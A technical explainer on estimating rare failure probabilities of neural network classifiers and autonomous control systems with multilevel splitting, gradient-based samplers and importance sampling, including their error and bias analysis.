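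Varying the number of particles, N, between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference to how closely the mean estimate matched the plain Monte Carlo result. But N mostly affects how far individual runs scatter around their mean, so a single run with 1,000 particles is less reliable than one with 100,000. For p = 10⁻⁶ and ρ = 0.1, the ideal relative error is 23% with 1,000 particles and 2.3% with 100,000.

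If repeated runs give different estimates, the tester needs more particles (a larger N). If the estimates are similar across runs but change when M doubles, the particles are not moving enough, and adding more of them won't help much. A sensible order is to start with ρ = 0.1, raise M until the estimate stabilizes, and then raise N until the spread between runs is acceptable.

### Larger inputs and larger networks

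Six inputs are very few, so Webb and colleagues repeated the test on images. They trained simple networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and on small color photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). They added uniform L∞ noise of various sizes to ten test images, using 10,000 particles and ρ = 0.1. A splitting estimate took a few minutes, compared with around twenty minutes for plain Monte Carlo with 5 × 10⁹ samples.

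For the digits, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. The photographs have 3,072 input values, about four times as many as the digits, and needed more moves for comparable accuracy. The experiments used up to 2,000 moves. Rarer failures also required more moves. An image has far more directions to explore than a six-number input, and a particle must take many small random steps before it stops resembling its parent.

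The largest network they tried was a DenseNet with about 2 million parameters, which sorts photographs into 100 classes. The graphics card could hold only 300 images at once, so they set N to 300, though a larger N is possible if the program processes the particles in batches. Each multilevel splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain Monte Carlo with 5 × 10⁶ samples. The two methods agreed wherever plain Monte Carlo could give an answer.

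This agreement covers only the easier part of the range. With 5 × 10⁶ samples, plain Monte Carlo has a 10% error at p = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and would find only five failures on average at p = 10⁻⁶. For rarer failures, the only check was to compare runs with fewer moves against the run with the most moves. The estimates stabilized as M increased, which is encouraging, but every run could still be missing the same failing region. A graph of log p can also make the error from using few particles look small. Even in the ideal case, 300 particles give a relative error of about 42% at p = 10⁻⁶, which shifts the base-10 logarithm by only about 0.2.

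These are early results, and the networks are small by current standards. The number of calls to the network doesn't depend directly on its number of parameters, so in principle the method carries over to much larger networks. But each call to a larger network takes longer, fewer inputs fit in memory at once, and inputs with more dimensions need more moves.

### Replacing one particle at a time

As ρ increases, the run discards fewer particles at each level. At the largest value, ρ = 1 − 1/N, it discards only one, which is called the Last Particle method. *Simulation and Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and Extreme Probabilities* (Guyader, Hengartner and Matzner-Løber, 2011) illustrates this method with DVD copy protection. A player checks each file for a hidden watermark, and manufacturers claimed that the probability of a false detection was only about 10⁻¹² per decision, which is far too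 low to check by playing unmarked files.

The program finds the particle with the lowest score and makes that score the new level. It deletes the particle, copies one of the others at random, and applies M moves to the copy, rejecting any that fall below the level. The other N − 1 particles stay where they are. When even the lowest particle is a failure, the run stops. If it has made J replacements, the estimate is

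(1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

In the ten-particle example, the program would delete the particle at −1.53, multiply the estimate by 0.9, and replace the particle with a moved copy of one of the other nine.

In the ideal case, J follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p). With 100 particles and p = 10⁻⁶, a run makes about 1,380 replacements on average, and a run that makes 1,375 gives an estimate of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Here too, the tester can limit the run by stopping once enough replacements have been made that the estimate would fall below P_min.

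Bréhier and colleagues analyzed a general algorithm that replaces the k lowest particles at each step. They found that, with many particles, k = 1 gives the lowest variance and takes the least computation. The bias result at larger ρ doesn't transfer directly to Last Particle, even though Last Particle takes ρ as close to 1 as possible. The test that showed the bias applied M moves to all N particles at every level, while Last Particle moves only the replacement.

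Last Particle saves network calls but uses parallel hardware poorly, because it must finish one replacement before starting the next. In ordinary AMLS, the N particles move independently, so a graphics card can process them as a batch, and only the levels and the moves within each level have to run in sequence. Tit and colleagues, who used Last Particle on image classifiers in 2021, acknowledge that it is "not GPU friendly" and process several images in parallel instead.

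Walter (2014) showed in *Moving Particles* how to run a single estimate in parallel. The program splits the particles into small groups, runs Last Particle on each, adds up the replacements from all groups, and uses the total number of particles as N in the formula. In the ideal case, this is as accurate as one large run. In tests with 1,000 particles in total, the results were about the same when each group had at least ten particles.

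The table compares the three methods for p = 10⁻⁶, a target error of 10% and 1,000 moves, again in the ideal case. The last column gives the number of calls, or batches of calls, that must run one after another.

| Method | Particles | Network calls | Successive calls or batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLS, ρ = 0.1 | 5,400 | 3.2 × 10⁷ | 6,000 |
| Last Particle | 1,380 | 1.9 × 10⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁷ |
| Last Particle in 138 groups of ten | 1,380 | 1.9 × 10⁷ | about 170,000 |

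AMLS will finish much sooner than Last Particle on a small network, because a GPU can process thousands of inputs in almost the same time as one. If the network is so large that a few inputs fill the GPU, the total number of calls to the network determines the running time, and Last Particle is faster.

The number of moves affects the number of calls far more than the choice between these methods does. By Walter's formula, Last Particle with 20 moves needs fewer calls than plain Monte Carlo once p is below about 10⁻³. With 1,000 moves, p must be below about 7 × 10⁻⁶. Using fewer moves is safe only if the particles still spread out properly.

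Tit and colleagues report that their method needs four orders of magnitude less computation than that of Webb and colleagues, but the settings they compare give it a less accurate estimate. Their method uses 2 particles and about 50 moves, while Webb and colleagues' uses 1,000 of each. With two particles, every replacement halves the estimate. A run at p = 10⁻⁶ makes about 28 replacements, give or take 5, so the estimate is typically off by a factor of up to 40 in either direction. That can be accurate enough to decide whether p is above or below a limit many orders of magnitude away, which was their purpose, but not to distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in ten million.

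## Moving the samples, with and without gradients

If a splitting run did not move the particles after each round of copying, they would quickly lose their variety. With 10,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, about 1,000 distinct inputs would survive the first level and about 100 the second. After the fourth level, every particle would be a copy of the best input in the first batch, and the score could not rise further.

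The moves have to produce new inputs without changing the distribution being sampled. At level L, this target is the input distribution restricted to inputs that score L or higher. The survivors already follow the target, so a valid move only has to ensure that particles that follow it before the move also follow it afterward.

Moving every particle toward failure breaks this rule. In the linear example, 10% of the inputs above the first level (u·x = 1.28) are also above the second (2.33). If the program moved every particle 0.5 closer to the failing region, 34% would be above the second level, and the estimate of p would be more than three times too high after one step.

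The usual safeguard is the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The program proposes a new position y for a particle at x and accepts it with probability

min(1, π(y)q(y→x) / [π(x)q(x→y)]),

where π is the target density and q(x→y) is the density of proposing y from x. After a rejection, the particle stays at x. Under this rule, particles that follow the target move from x to y as often as from y to x, so the distribution doesn't change. The target density appears only as a ratio, so any constant factor cancels. This is essential for splitting, because the constant for a restricted distribution is the very probability that the run is trying to estimate.

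### Random steps

The simplest proposal is a random walk, y = x + sG, where s is the step size and G is a fresh vector of standard normal numbers. It is symmetric, so the two q terms cancel. Under uniform noise, π is constant inside the cube, so the program only has to reject steps that leave the cube or fall below the level. Webb and colleagues used a random walk with uniform instead of normal steps.

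When the particles are standard normal vectors, π(y)/π(x) is exp[(‖x‖² − ‖y‖²)/2]. In high dimensions, a random step nearly always makes the vector longer, and so less probable. With 784 pixels and s = 0.1, the rule would reject about 84% of steps before the program checked the score.

A small change to the proposal solves this:

y = (x + sG)/√(1 + s²).

If each coordinate of x has variance 1, then each coordinate of x + sG has variance 1 + s², and dividing by √(1 + s²) brings it back to 1. The proposal therefore preserves the standard normal distribution by itself in any dimension, and it moves from x to y exactly as often as from y to x. The sampler then only has to check whether y scores at least L, which takes one network call.

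The step size still matters because a tiny step rarely fails the check but leaves a copy almost identical to its parent, while a large step usually takes the score below the level. The table shows this trade-off for the linear example at the fourth level, where u·x must stay above 3.72. The correlation is between the old and new values of a pixel that has little influence on the score. The last column is approximate because it is calculated as if every attempt were equally likely to succeed.

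| Step size s | Attempts accepted | Correlation after one accepted move | Attempts until correlation falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 0.995 | 550 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 0.98 | 170 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.89 | 60 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.71 | 75 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.45 | 270 |

The sampler wastes most of its computation here at an acceptance rate of 84%, even though that rate looks good. The expected squared jump distance is a better guide. It is the average squared distance a particle travels per attempt, counting a rejected attempt as zero. In the table, it is highest at s = 0.5. The best step size shrinks as the levels rise, so a program should retune it at every level.

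### Steps that follow the gradient

A random walk uses the score only to accept or reject proposed moves. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for a neural network's weights during training, can also compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input. This gradient gives the direction in which the score rises fastest and how steeply it rises. Tit and colleagues count one gradient as two network calls.

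Let U(x) = −ln π(x), so that U is low where the target density is high. A Langevin move takes a step downhill on U and adds noise:

y = x − (h²/2)∇U(x) + hG,

where h is the step size. The downhill drift makes the proposal asymmetric, so the acceptance rule needs the gradient at y as well as at x.

A Hamiltonian move treats the particle as a ball rolling over the landscape U. The program gives the particle a random momentum P, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and repeats three updates:

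1. P ← P − (h/2)∇U(x)
2. x ← x + hP
3. P ← P − (h/2)∇U(x)

After several repetitions, it accepts the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H = U(x) + ‖P‖²/2 is the total energy. An exact simulation would conserve energy and never cause a rejection. Longer steps increase the energy error and therefore cause more rejections, which is the same trade-off as before. A single repetition gives exactly the same position as the Langevin move. More repetitions carry the particle further in a consistent direction, but each requires another gradient.

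Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that simply shifting samples along the gradient squeezes them together in some places and spreads them out in others. Correcting for that distortion requires second derivatives, which take far too much computation for a large model. The Hamiltonian updates, which use momentum, preserve volume and so need no such correction.

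Tit and colleagues tune both h and the number of repetitions with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the settings that produce the largest squared jumps and tries variations of them.

### From hard levels to smooth weights

Gradient moves work poorly in ordinary splitting. Above the level L, the target density is the input density times a constant, so its gradient contains no information about the score. For standard normal particles, ∇U(x) is x, and the drift pulls every particle back toward the original image and away from failure. Below L, the density is zero and U has no gradient. The program would therefore spend compute on gradients that mostly push particles toward the boundary at L.

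Tit and colleagues replace the wall with a slope. They define

V(x) = max(0, −s(x)),

where s(x) is now the score. V is zero for a failing input and otherwise measures how far the score is from the failure threshold. They then give each input a weight exp(−βV(x)), where β starts at 0 and rises during the run. At β = 1, a noisy 7 with a score of −8 has a weight of 0.0003, one with a score of −2.5 has a weight of 0.08, and a failing input has a weight of 1. No input has a weight of zero, so a particle can pass through a region of lower scores on its way to a better one. For inputs that don't fail, the gradient is now

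∇U(x) = x − β∇s(x),

so β controls how strongly the drift pulls toward failure.

The estimate of p comes from the constants that normalize these distributions. Write π₀ for the input distribution and

π_β(x) = exp(−βV(x))π₀(x)/Z_β, with Z_β = E₀[exp(−βV)],

where E₀ is the average over the input distribution. At β = 0 every weight is 1, so Z₀ = 1. As β grows without limit, the weight of every input that doesn't fail goes to zero, and Z_β approaches the probability that V = 0, which is p. For any two values β < β′,

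Z_β′ = E₀[exp(−(β′ − β)V) exp(−βV)] = Z_β × E_β[exp(−(β′ − β)V)],

where E_β is the average over π_β. The ratio Z_β′/Z_β is therefore an average that the program can estimate from its current particles. Multiplying the ratios for 0 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_K = ∞ cancels every constant except the first and last:

p = (Z_β₁/Z_β₀) × (Z_β₂/Z_β₁) × … × (Z_β_K/Z_β_(K−1)).

This plays the same role as the splitting identity, with average weights in place of survival shares. The last factor, where β jumps to infinity, is the share of particles that fail.

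The linear example has exact answers because the weight only shifts the normal distribution of u·x upward by β until it reaches the failure threshold at 4.75.

| β | Average u·x | Z_β | Share of particles that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 16% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 52% |

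If β rises too fast, a few particles carry nearly all the weight and the estimated ratio becomes unreliable. If it rises too slowly, the run wastes network calls. Tit and colleagues set each increase by the effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², with wᵢ = exp(−(β′ − β)V(xᵢ)),

which equals N when all N weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. The program searches for the β′ at which the effective sample size is a chosen fraction of N. Fractions between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well, but Tit and colleagues had no theory for the choice and recommend tuning it for each network architecture. At 0.9, the first increase in the linear example is about 0.32, so the run needs about ten increases just to reach β = 3. Splitting with ρ = 0.1 needs only six levels in total.

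Before moving the particles, the program keeps each one with probability exp[−(β′ − β)(V − V_min)], where V_min is the lowest V in the population, and replaces the others with copies of those it kept. The particle with the lowest V is always kept, and particles closer to failure are more likely to be kept than those farther away.

### How much the gradients helped

Tit and colleagues compared four samplers.

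| Sampler | Distributions | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | Smooth weights | Hamiltonian, with tuned length |
| Langevin | Smooth weights | Langevin |
| Random walk | Smooth weights | (x + sG)/√(1 + s²) |
| Splitting | Hard levels, ρ = 0.1 | Uniform random steps, with Webb and colleagues' own code |

They began with a linear model, whose true p they knew, and ran each sampler 200 times at each setting with up to 1,024 particles. At p = 10⁻⁶, the samplers with gradients had smaller errors with few network calls, but the advantage disappeared as the number of calls grew. At p = 10⁻¹², they were clearly better at every number of calls tested, and the random walk did badly. Hamiltonian and Langevin moves performed about equally well.

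The experiment on handwritten digits used uniform L∞ noise around one correctly classified image, with 100 runs per setting. The true p was unknown, so the reference value came from 200 large Hamiltonian runs, each with 4,096 particles and 200 moves per stage. With noise of 0.15, splitting needed at least 500 moves per level before its average matched the reference, while the Hamiltonian sampler needed 10 moves per stage and its estimates varied much less between runs.

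The Hamiltonian sampler doesn't use fifty times less compute, because one move can involve several gradients, each equivalent to two calls, and the smooth schedule may need more stages. The comparison also changes the distributions, the proposal and the use of gradients at once. The random-walk sampler is a fairer control, since it differs from the gradient samplers only in its moves. It too gave estimates well below the reference when it made few moves, while both gradient samplers were close to it with five. With noise of 0.18, where failures are more common, the random walk was less biased, but the gradient samplers' estimates still varied less.

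Langevin moves were slightly more efficient than Hamiltonian moves on the digits. This is odd because a Hamiltonian sampler with a single repetition is a Langevin sampler, so a well-tuned Hamiltonian sampler should be at least as efficient. Tit and colleagues suspect that they tuned the number of repetitions far from optimally. Langevin moves seem the better choice for a first attempt because they have one fewer setting to tune.

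The largest tests used two classifiers of ImageNet photographs, MobileNetV2 (about 3.4 million parameters) and ResNet18 (about 11 million), with 50 runs per setting. On ResNet18, splitting returned zero even with many particles and moves, so the graph of results leaves it out. On MobileNetV2, splitting and the random walk both tended to underestimate p. On ResNet18, the random walk was less biased but varied more than the gradient samplers. These results show that smooth weights with gradients can produce an estimate where splitting fails, but they cover only one image per network.

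The graphs for the digits and photographs average the logarithm of the estimates, which exaggerates the effect of runs with low estimates. An estimator that is right on average can look too low on these graphs if most runs are slightly low and a few are far too high. Tit and colleagues interpret underestimation as a symptom of high variance.

Gradients help least when the failure isn't very rare or the budget is large. They are useless where rounding has made the score flat. A tester who can only query the network through an online service can't compute them. Text has no gradient in the usual sense because words are discrete, but Langevin moves can work on a language model's internal activations.

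### Starting from an attack

Adversarial attacks can also use gradients to search directly for a small change to the input that makes the network fail. Testers mostly use these attacks to study the worst case, but Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use the result of an attack to decide where to draw random samples.

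The method builds on an older idea from structural engineering. If the particles are standard normal vectors, the density falls with distance from the origin, so the most probable failing input, x*, is the one closest to the origin, at distance b. The first-order reliability method (FORM) treats the boundary of the failing region as flat at x* and estimates p as Φ(−b), the probability that a standard normal number is below −b. A second-order version, SORM, also accounts for the boundary's curvature.

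Importance sampling uses x* differently. The program draws samples from a normal distribution centered on x* instead of the origin, counts the failures and gives each one the weight

exp(b²/2 − x*·x).

In the linear example, b is 4.75 and half of the samples fail. Importance sampling needs about 540 samples, plus the computation for the search, to reach a relative error of 10% at p = 10⁻⁶. Splitting with 1,000 moves took 3.2 × 10⁷ calls to reach the same error. At p = 10⁻¹², importance sampling needs about 800 samples.

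A linear classifier is the ideal case, and even a slight bend in the boundary can spoil the result. Suppose an input fails only if u·x exceeds 4.75 + 0.0005R², where R² is the sum of the squares of the other 783 coordinates. R² is usually close to 783, so the threshold is about 5.14 and p is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. FORM still gives 10⁻⁶, since the nearest failing point hasn't moved. Importance sampling corrects the error, because about a third of its samples still fail. If the bend is ten times sharper, the typical threshold rises to 8.7, and only about one sample in 20,000 fails.

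This sensitivity may explain the limits that Tit and Furon acknowledge. Their method gave accurate estimates for various models on handwritten digits and on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, but it can't handle data with as many dimensions as ImageNet, and it depends on the attack succeeding. *Statistical Reliability ML* (2024), a software package from the French technology company Thales, implements plain Monte Carlo, FORM and importance sampling around x*. It can search for x* with Newton's method or with a standard library of attacks.

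The method has a more serious weakness when there are several failing regions. Suppose the linear classifier also fails on the opposite side, when u·x is below −4.75. The true p is now 2 × 10⁻⁶. Samples centered on x* will essentially never reach the other region, so the method returns 10⁻⁶ with a small reported error. Repeating the sampling from the same center gives the same wrong answer. If the attack finds the less probable of two regions, the estimate can be wrong by orders of magnitude.

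Restarting the attack from many random points doesn't always help. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* includes a two-dimensional function with three peaks, designed so that the gradient near the origin leads to only two of them. Of 1,000 gradient searches from random starting points, 499 ended at one peak, 501 at another and none at the third. A method that gradually raised the threshold, refitting a mixture of normal distributions to the best samples at each step, found all three. This example supports working through levels, although a splitting run can also miss a region.

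The same work shows why a tester shouldn't narrow the sampling distribution too much around a failure. To estimate the probability that a standard normal number exceeds 4, fitting a normal distribution by a common criterion gives a mean of 4.23 and a variance of 0.047. This distribution matches the failing values closely, but the estimate has infinite variance because values well above 4.23 are sampled too rarely and get very large weights. In this example, the sampling distribution's variance has to stay above half the original to keep the estimate's variance finite.

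In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues handle multiple failing regions by finding all the "dominating points", the most probable failing points of the different parts of the failing set. They find them with mixed integer programming, a form of exact optimization. This gives the efficiency guarantees that a single attack lacks, but exact optimization requires far more computation as the network grows, as it does in formal verification.

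### Driving and control systems

A simulated drive can take much longer than a call to an image classifier, so the time per sample matters more. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) ran about 8 × 10⁸ plain simulations of a car at an intersection. The runs took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures, or about six per million.

Sinha and colleagues developed neural bridge sampling for such systems. It uses the same smooth exponential weights and Hamiltonian moves that Tit and colleagues later applied to classifiers, and makes two additions. It estimates each ratio of normalizing constants from the particles on both sides of an increase in β, as

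Z_β′/Z_β = E_β[exp(−(β′ − β)V/2)] / E_β′[exp((β′ − β)V/2)].

Bridge sampling averages over both populations, which makes the estimate less dependent on a few heavily weighted particles. The second addition is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that the program trains at each stage to map the current particles onto a standard normal distribution. Moves in this warped space are easier because long, thin or curved regions become rounder. The warping adds only two simulator calls per particle at each stage.

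Sinha and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator calls and repeated each test ten times. The table shows relative errors, which are the square roots of their published mean-square errors. For the two racing agents, the errors include only the scatter between runs.

| Test | p | Plain Monte Carlo | Splitting | Smooth weights and gradients | The same with warping |
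|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional function | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing agent 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| Racing agent 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Gradients alone made surprisingly little difference. Without warping, the gradient method did worse than splitting in two of the six tests and only slightly better in both racing tests. Ten repetitions are too few to tell the closer results apart, but the gradient method with warping had the lowest error in every test.

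MountainCar, in which a controller drives an underpowered car up a hill, shows why. Earlier work had formally verified the controller for a car that starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a tiny random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the controller then failed about 16 times per million runs. The failing region was so thin and curved that particles could hardly move within it, and both splitting and unwarped gradients did worse than plain Monte Carlo.

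The racing simulator provided no gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model to its results and used that model's gradients. The model also took less compute to run than the simulator. The two racing agents had almost identical average rewards, 903 and 899, but their rates of very low rewards differed by a factor of about 2.6.

Newer methods still combine smooth weights with importance sampling. *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling* (Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues, 2026) scales each particle's Langevin move by the spread of the whole population, so the particles adapt to stretched regions without a trained flow. It then builds an importance sampling distribution from the particles. One version needs no gradients. The paper tests the method on small mathematical problems and a model of atmospheric flow, not on neural networks, and its convergence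 theorem requires more particles than dimensions. A digit image would need at least 786 particles, which is manageable, but an ImageNet photograph would need about 150,000.

*Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2025) reduces the number of compute-heavy simulations by using a fast approximate model alongside the accurate one. In tests that included a composite beam and a heat equation, this method had lower errors than the alternatives, especially in high dimensions.

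Industry practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, said they already use simpler versions of these methods, such as subset simulation and Markov chain moves. Their main obstacle is the large number of variables needed to describe a traffic scenario.

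## Error, bias and failure regions the run never reaches

The error figures so far assume an ideal splitting run, in which every new particle is an independent draw from the inputs above the current level. With K levels, the relative variance is then about

K(1 − ρ)/(ρN).

For p = 10⁻⁶ with 1,000 particles and ρ = 0.1, the relative variance is 0.054, which corresponds to the 23% relative error mentioned earlier. As ρ approaches 1, the number of levels rises, each level contributes less, and the total approaches |ln p|/N, the relative variance of Last Particle. Here that is 0.0138, a relative error of 12%.

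The score doesn't appear in either formula. In an ideal run, any score that varies continuously, good or bad, gives the same error, because the fresh draws cover everything above the level in the right proportions. A bad score can ruin a real run only because the moves are imperfect.

### What the proofs guarantee

The proof by Bréhier and colleagues that the estimate is unbiased covers only ideal runs. They note that Metropolis-Hastings moves introduce bias and correlations between particles, and that both disappear only as the number of moves goes to infinity.

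Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues later proved, without the ideal assumption, that the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of particles when the method simulates a random process over time (*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, 2015). A copy repeats its parent's path until the path crosses the level, then continues with fresh random numbers, so the continuation is an exact draw from what could happen next. A noisy image has no such continuation, so the proof doesn't cover the usual tests of classifiers.

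The proof also requires the program to handle ties correctly. One faulty version always replaced a fixed number of particles, even when more of them were tied at the lowest level. Across six million runs, its average estimate was 1.4 × 10⁻¹², while the true value was about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding can also cause tied scores in a neural network test.

For noisy images, the estimate is unbiased if the tester fixes the levels in advance and uses valid moves, even if those moves spread the particles slowly. The extreme case of no moves shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 particles pass the first level and 3 of those would also pass the second. The program copies the 100 until there are 1,000 again, and on average 3% of the copies pass the second level. The estimate therefore averages 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.003, the share of the original sample that passes both levels. That share is the plain Monte Carlo estimate,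 which is right on average. Tit and colleagues give the corresponding result for smooth weights.

Setting levels from the current particles introduces a bias, which Wang and colleagues put at order 1/N. To avoid it, a tester can choose the levels and step sizes in a pilot run, then keep them fixed in a fresh run. But an unbiased run can still be useless for rare failures, as in the example where the particles never move.

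A central limit theorem gives more information about the error. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, proved one for the real Last Particle algorithm, without ideal draws. As N grows, √N times the error approaches a normal distribution centered on zero. The theorem covers continuous random paths under three conditions:

- The score is continuous, and the distribution of paths changes continuously with the starting point.
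- A path that reaches a level immediately goes above it.
- The chance of reaching failure stays above some positive minimum, whatever the starting point.

The variance σ² of that normal distribution lies in the range

−p² ln p ≤ σ² ≤ 2p(1 − p).

The variance reaches its lower limit when the score ranks states by their probability of going on to fail, but these probabilities are usually harder to calculate than p itself. The upper limit is twice the variance of plain Monte Carlo with N samples. For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, these limits correspond to relative errors of 12% and about 4,500%. Splitting with a very bad score can therefore be worse than plain Monte Carlo, although its variance stays finite, which isn't guaranteed with importance sampling. The theorem also doesn't establish whether 1,000 particles are enough for the normal approximation to be accurate.

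### Correlated copies and skewed estimates

If the moves have no effect at a level, 1,000 particles copied from 100 survivors contain no more information than the 100 did. If this happened at every level, the error would rise from the ideal 23% to about 73%, even if the errors at different levels were independent.

Errors can also carry over from one level to the next. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, derives the usual approximation for the total error, which has a term for every pair of levels:

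(relative error)² ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼrᵢⱼ,

where cᵢ is the relative error of the share at level i, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the shares at levels i and j. With 1,000 independent particles per level and ρ = 0.1, each cᵢ is 9.5%. Six uncorrelated levels give the familiar 23%, but six perfectly correlated levels give 57%.

The estimates are also skewed. Each one is a product, so errors multiply, and the logarithm of the estimate is usually closer to normally distributed than the estimate itself. Breitung found this in 500 runs of subset simulation on a smooth two-dimensional example. Confidence intervals there were meaningful when calculated on the logarithmic scale, but not when calculated from the mean and standard deviation of the raw estimates.

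Even in ideal runs, the estimates are skewed when there are few particles. With ten particles and p = 10⁻⁶, the median Last Particle estimate is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁷, and about 71% of runs fall below the true value. A minority of high estimates bring the average up to 10⁻⁶. With 100 particles, the median is only 7% too low.

The skew can be far worse when failure can happen in separate ways. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues simulated a point moving randomly between two valleys connected by an upper and a lower channel. They did two million runs with 100 particles each, using the point's horizontal position as the score. In about 0.08% of the runs that had successful paths, all of those paths went through the upper channel. These runs had an average estimate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for runs that used only the lower channel. Fewer than one run in a thousand therefore accounted for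 about three quarters of the overall average, 2.4 × 10⁻⁹.

A tester who made 100 runs would have a 92% chance of seeing none of these high estimates. In that case, the average would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a small error bar. Specialists call this "apparent bias", because the method is right on average but looks biased in any modest number of runs. When the score was instead the distance from the starting valley, about half of the successful runs used each channel, and the average was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹.

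### Why unbiasedness gives only a lower limit

If an estimate p̂ is never negative and is right on average, Markov's inequality gives

P(p̂ ≥ ap) ≤ 1/a

for any a above 1. If high estimates were more common than this, they would pull the average above p. Taking a = 20, we can say with 95% confidence that p is at least p̂/20. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ therefore supports the claim that p is at least 5 × 10⁻⁸.

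Several independent runs give a tighter lower bound on the failure probability p. The chance that five runs all return estimates of 2p or more is at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. So we can say with about 97% confidence that p is at least half the smallest of the five estimates.

An unbiased estimate does not give an upper limit on p. Plain Monte Carlo with a single sample is unbiased because it returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, but at p = 10⁻⁶ its estimate is too low 999,999 times in a million. Unbiasedness limits how often a tester will reject a network because the estimate is far too high. It does not limit how often a tester will accept one because the estimate is too low, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test.

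Wang and colleagues extend this kind of argument to every level of a run at once, but their bound also limits only overestimates. Setting an upper limit on p requires knowing how far estimates can fall below p. This is known in theory for an ideal Last Particle run, and Tit, Furon and Rousset based a pass-or-fail test on that result.

### A run that misses the larger region

Suppose noise can make the network read a 7 as either a 1 or a 9. Two standard normal numbers, u₁ and u₂, measure how far the noise pushes the image toward each. The score is the larger of

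- s₁ = 0.1u₁ − 0.85 up to u₁ = 3.5, and u₁ − 4 beyond it
- s₂ = u₂ − 2.3 up to u₂ = 2, and 0.1u₂ − 0.5 beyond it.

The network outputs the label 1 when u₁ exceeds 4 (probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵) and the label 9 when u₂ exceeds 5 (probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷). These formulas, with the signs reversed, are Breitung's first counterexample to subset simulation. The digits are only an illustration, but an ordinary classifier's score has the same form, because the logit margin is the largest of several differences, one for each wrong label.

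For typical noise, s₂ rises ten times as fast as s₁. The slopes reverse closer to failure, but by then a run may have lost every particle on the "1" side. The table shows the exact levels for ρ = 0.1.

| Level | Score | Probability of reaching it | Share on the "1" side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.69 | 10⁻¹ | 49% |
| 2 | −0.27 | 10⁻² | 1% |
| 3 | −0.19 | 10⁻³ | 7% |
| 4 | −0.11 | 10⁻⁴ | 51% |
| Failure | 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 99% |

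Breitung used 500 particles per level, so 50 survive the second level. On average, 0.5 of those 50 are on the "1" side. Even if all 500 were independent draws, 62% of runs would have no survivors on that side.

In an ideal run this wouldn't matter, because the next batch of fresh draws would include some inputs on the "1" side, but small random moves are very unlikely to reach them. A particle would have to pass through the corner where u₁ and u₂ are both high, which contains only about one ten-thousandth of the probability above the second level. If no particle gets through, the run continues toward u₂ = 5 and returns about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 110 times too low.

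In *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, Kanjilal and Bect (2026) repeated this example 10,000 times at each of several population sizes. They also tested a remedy that divides the space into sectors radiating from the origin and sets levels separately in each. The table gives the typical error as a factor, converted from their root-mean-square error in log₁₀ p.

| Particles per level | Average estimate, ordinary method | Typical error, ordinary method | Typical error, with sectors |
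|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 140 | factor of 6 |
| 500 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 78 | factor of 3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 36 | factor of 2 |
| 4,000 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | factor of 5 | factor of 1.5 |

The ordinary method's average estimate is within 9% of the truth at every size, but a single run with 500 particles is typically wrong by a factor of 78. This is probably because most runs miss the larger region, while the few that find it return estimates several times too high.

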